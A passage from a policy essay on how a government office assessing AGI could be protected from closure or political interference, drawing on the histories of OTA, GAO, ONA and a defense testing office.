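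OTA also had few powerful defenders. AIP's *On the Edge* (1995), written while the office was still open, quotes a Congressional Quarterly article that called it "an easy kill" because it had no large constituency to protect it. An AGI office could easily have the same problem. Its work would matter to everyone, but it wouldn't bring many jobs to any congressional district, and the companies it assessed might welcome its closure.

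Packard expected other organizations to take over OTA's work, but a plan to move most of its funds and analysts to the Congressional Research Service failed. According to NNCTA, nobody has replicated OTA's analytic capabilities. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, typically take two to three years to produce a consensus report. They generally recommend what Congress should do, whereas OTA laid out options and let members choose.

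GAO partly filled the gap, producing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. OTA had produced about 50 publications a year, although many were much shorter than a full assessment. In 2019 GAO created a larger technology office and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140.

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by providing money and appointing a new board. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. A revived OTA could check an AGI assessment for Congress even if the main office worked for the president.

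### Which protections have worked

A fixed term for the director offers little protection by itself. OTA's director had one, but the board could end it early, and it didn't help once the office lost its funding. GAO's head has a 15-year term that a president can't end alone, and GAO has been free to criticize Hegseth's cuts. But GAO also belongs to Congress, so Hegseth doesn't control its budget or staff. A five-year term might have stopped the government from firing the Commerce center's director within days, but it wouldn't have protected the rest of the staff.

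Senior career staff may deserve as much protection as the director. GAO found that the testing office's deputies had kept its work going through changes of director and administration. An AGI office would need the same continuity to keep its figures comparable over time, and a new political appointee can't provide that continuity.

None of these cases is a good test of multi-year funding. OTA depended on a yearly spending bill, so its opponents had to win only once. Three years of funding would have given its supporters time to find votes or a new home for the staff. But it would only have delayed OTA's closure, because Congress can take back money it has already provided, as it did with $0.7 million of OTA's 1995 budget. The $10.6 million for the testing office also shows that an agency can receive money for a task and still do little of it.

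Mandatory reports to Congress have been better at exposing damage than preventing it. The testing office missed its deadline without any obvious penalty. But much of what the public knows about the effects of Hegseth's cuts comes from the GAO audit, which a Senate committee had requested. The law creating an AGI office could require the director to send each report to Congress and the White House on the same day, without anyone else's approval. It could also require GAO to check the office's staffing every two years, starting before anyone has a reason to hide the figures.

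Having several customers looks like the most useful protection. ONA worked mainly for the secretary of defense, and one secretary could close it. OTA worked only for Congress, and some critics thought it paid attention mainly to its own board. The testing office reports to both the secretary and Congress, and it is still open. These three cases can't prove this, because the testing office is also backed by law. The National Intelligence Council had many powerful readers and a legal duty to produce estimates, but it still lost many of its senior officers.

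An AGI office would need several customers because many people make the decisions it could inform. The National Security Council, the White House budget office and the congressional committees on defense, intelligence and commerce would be a good start. They should all receive the same paper at the same time, so that none could bury it or ask for changes first. A paper with that many readers is more likely to leak, so the director would have to put the most sensitive intelligence in a separate annex that only a few readers could see.
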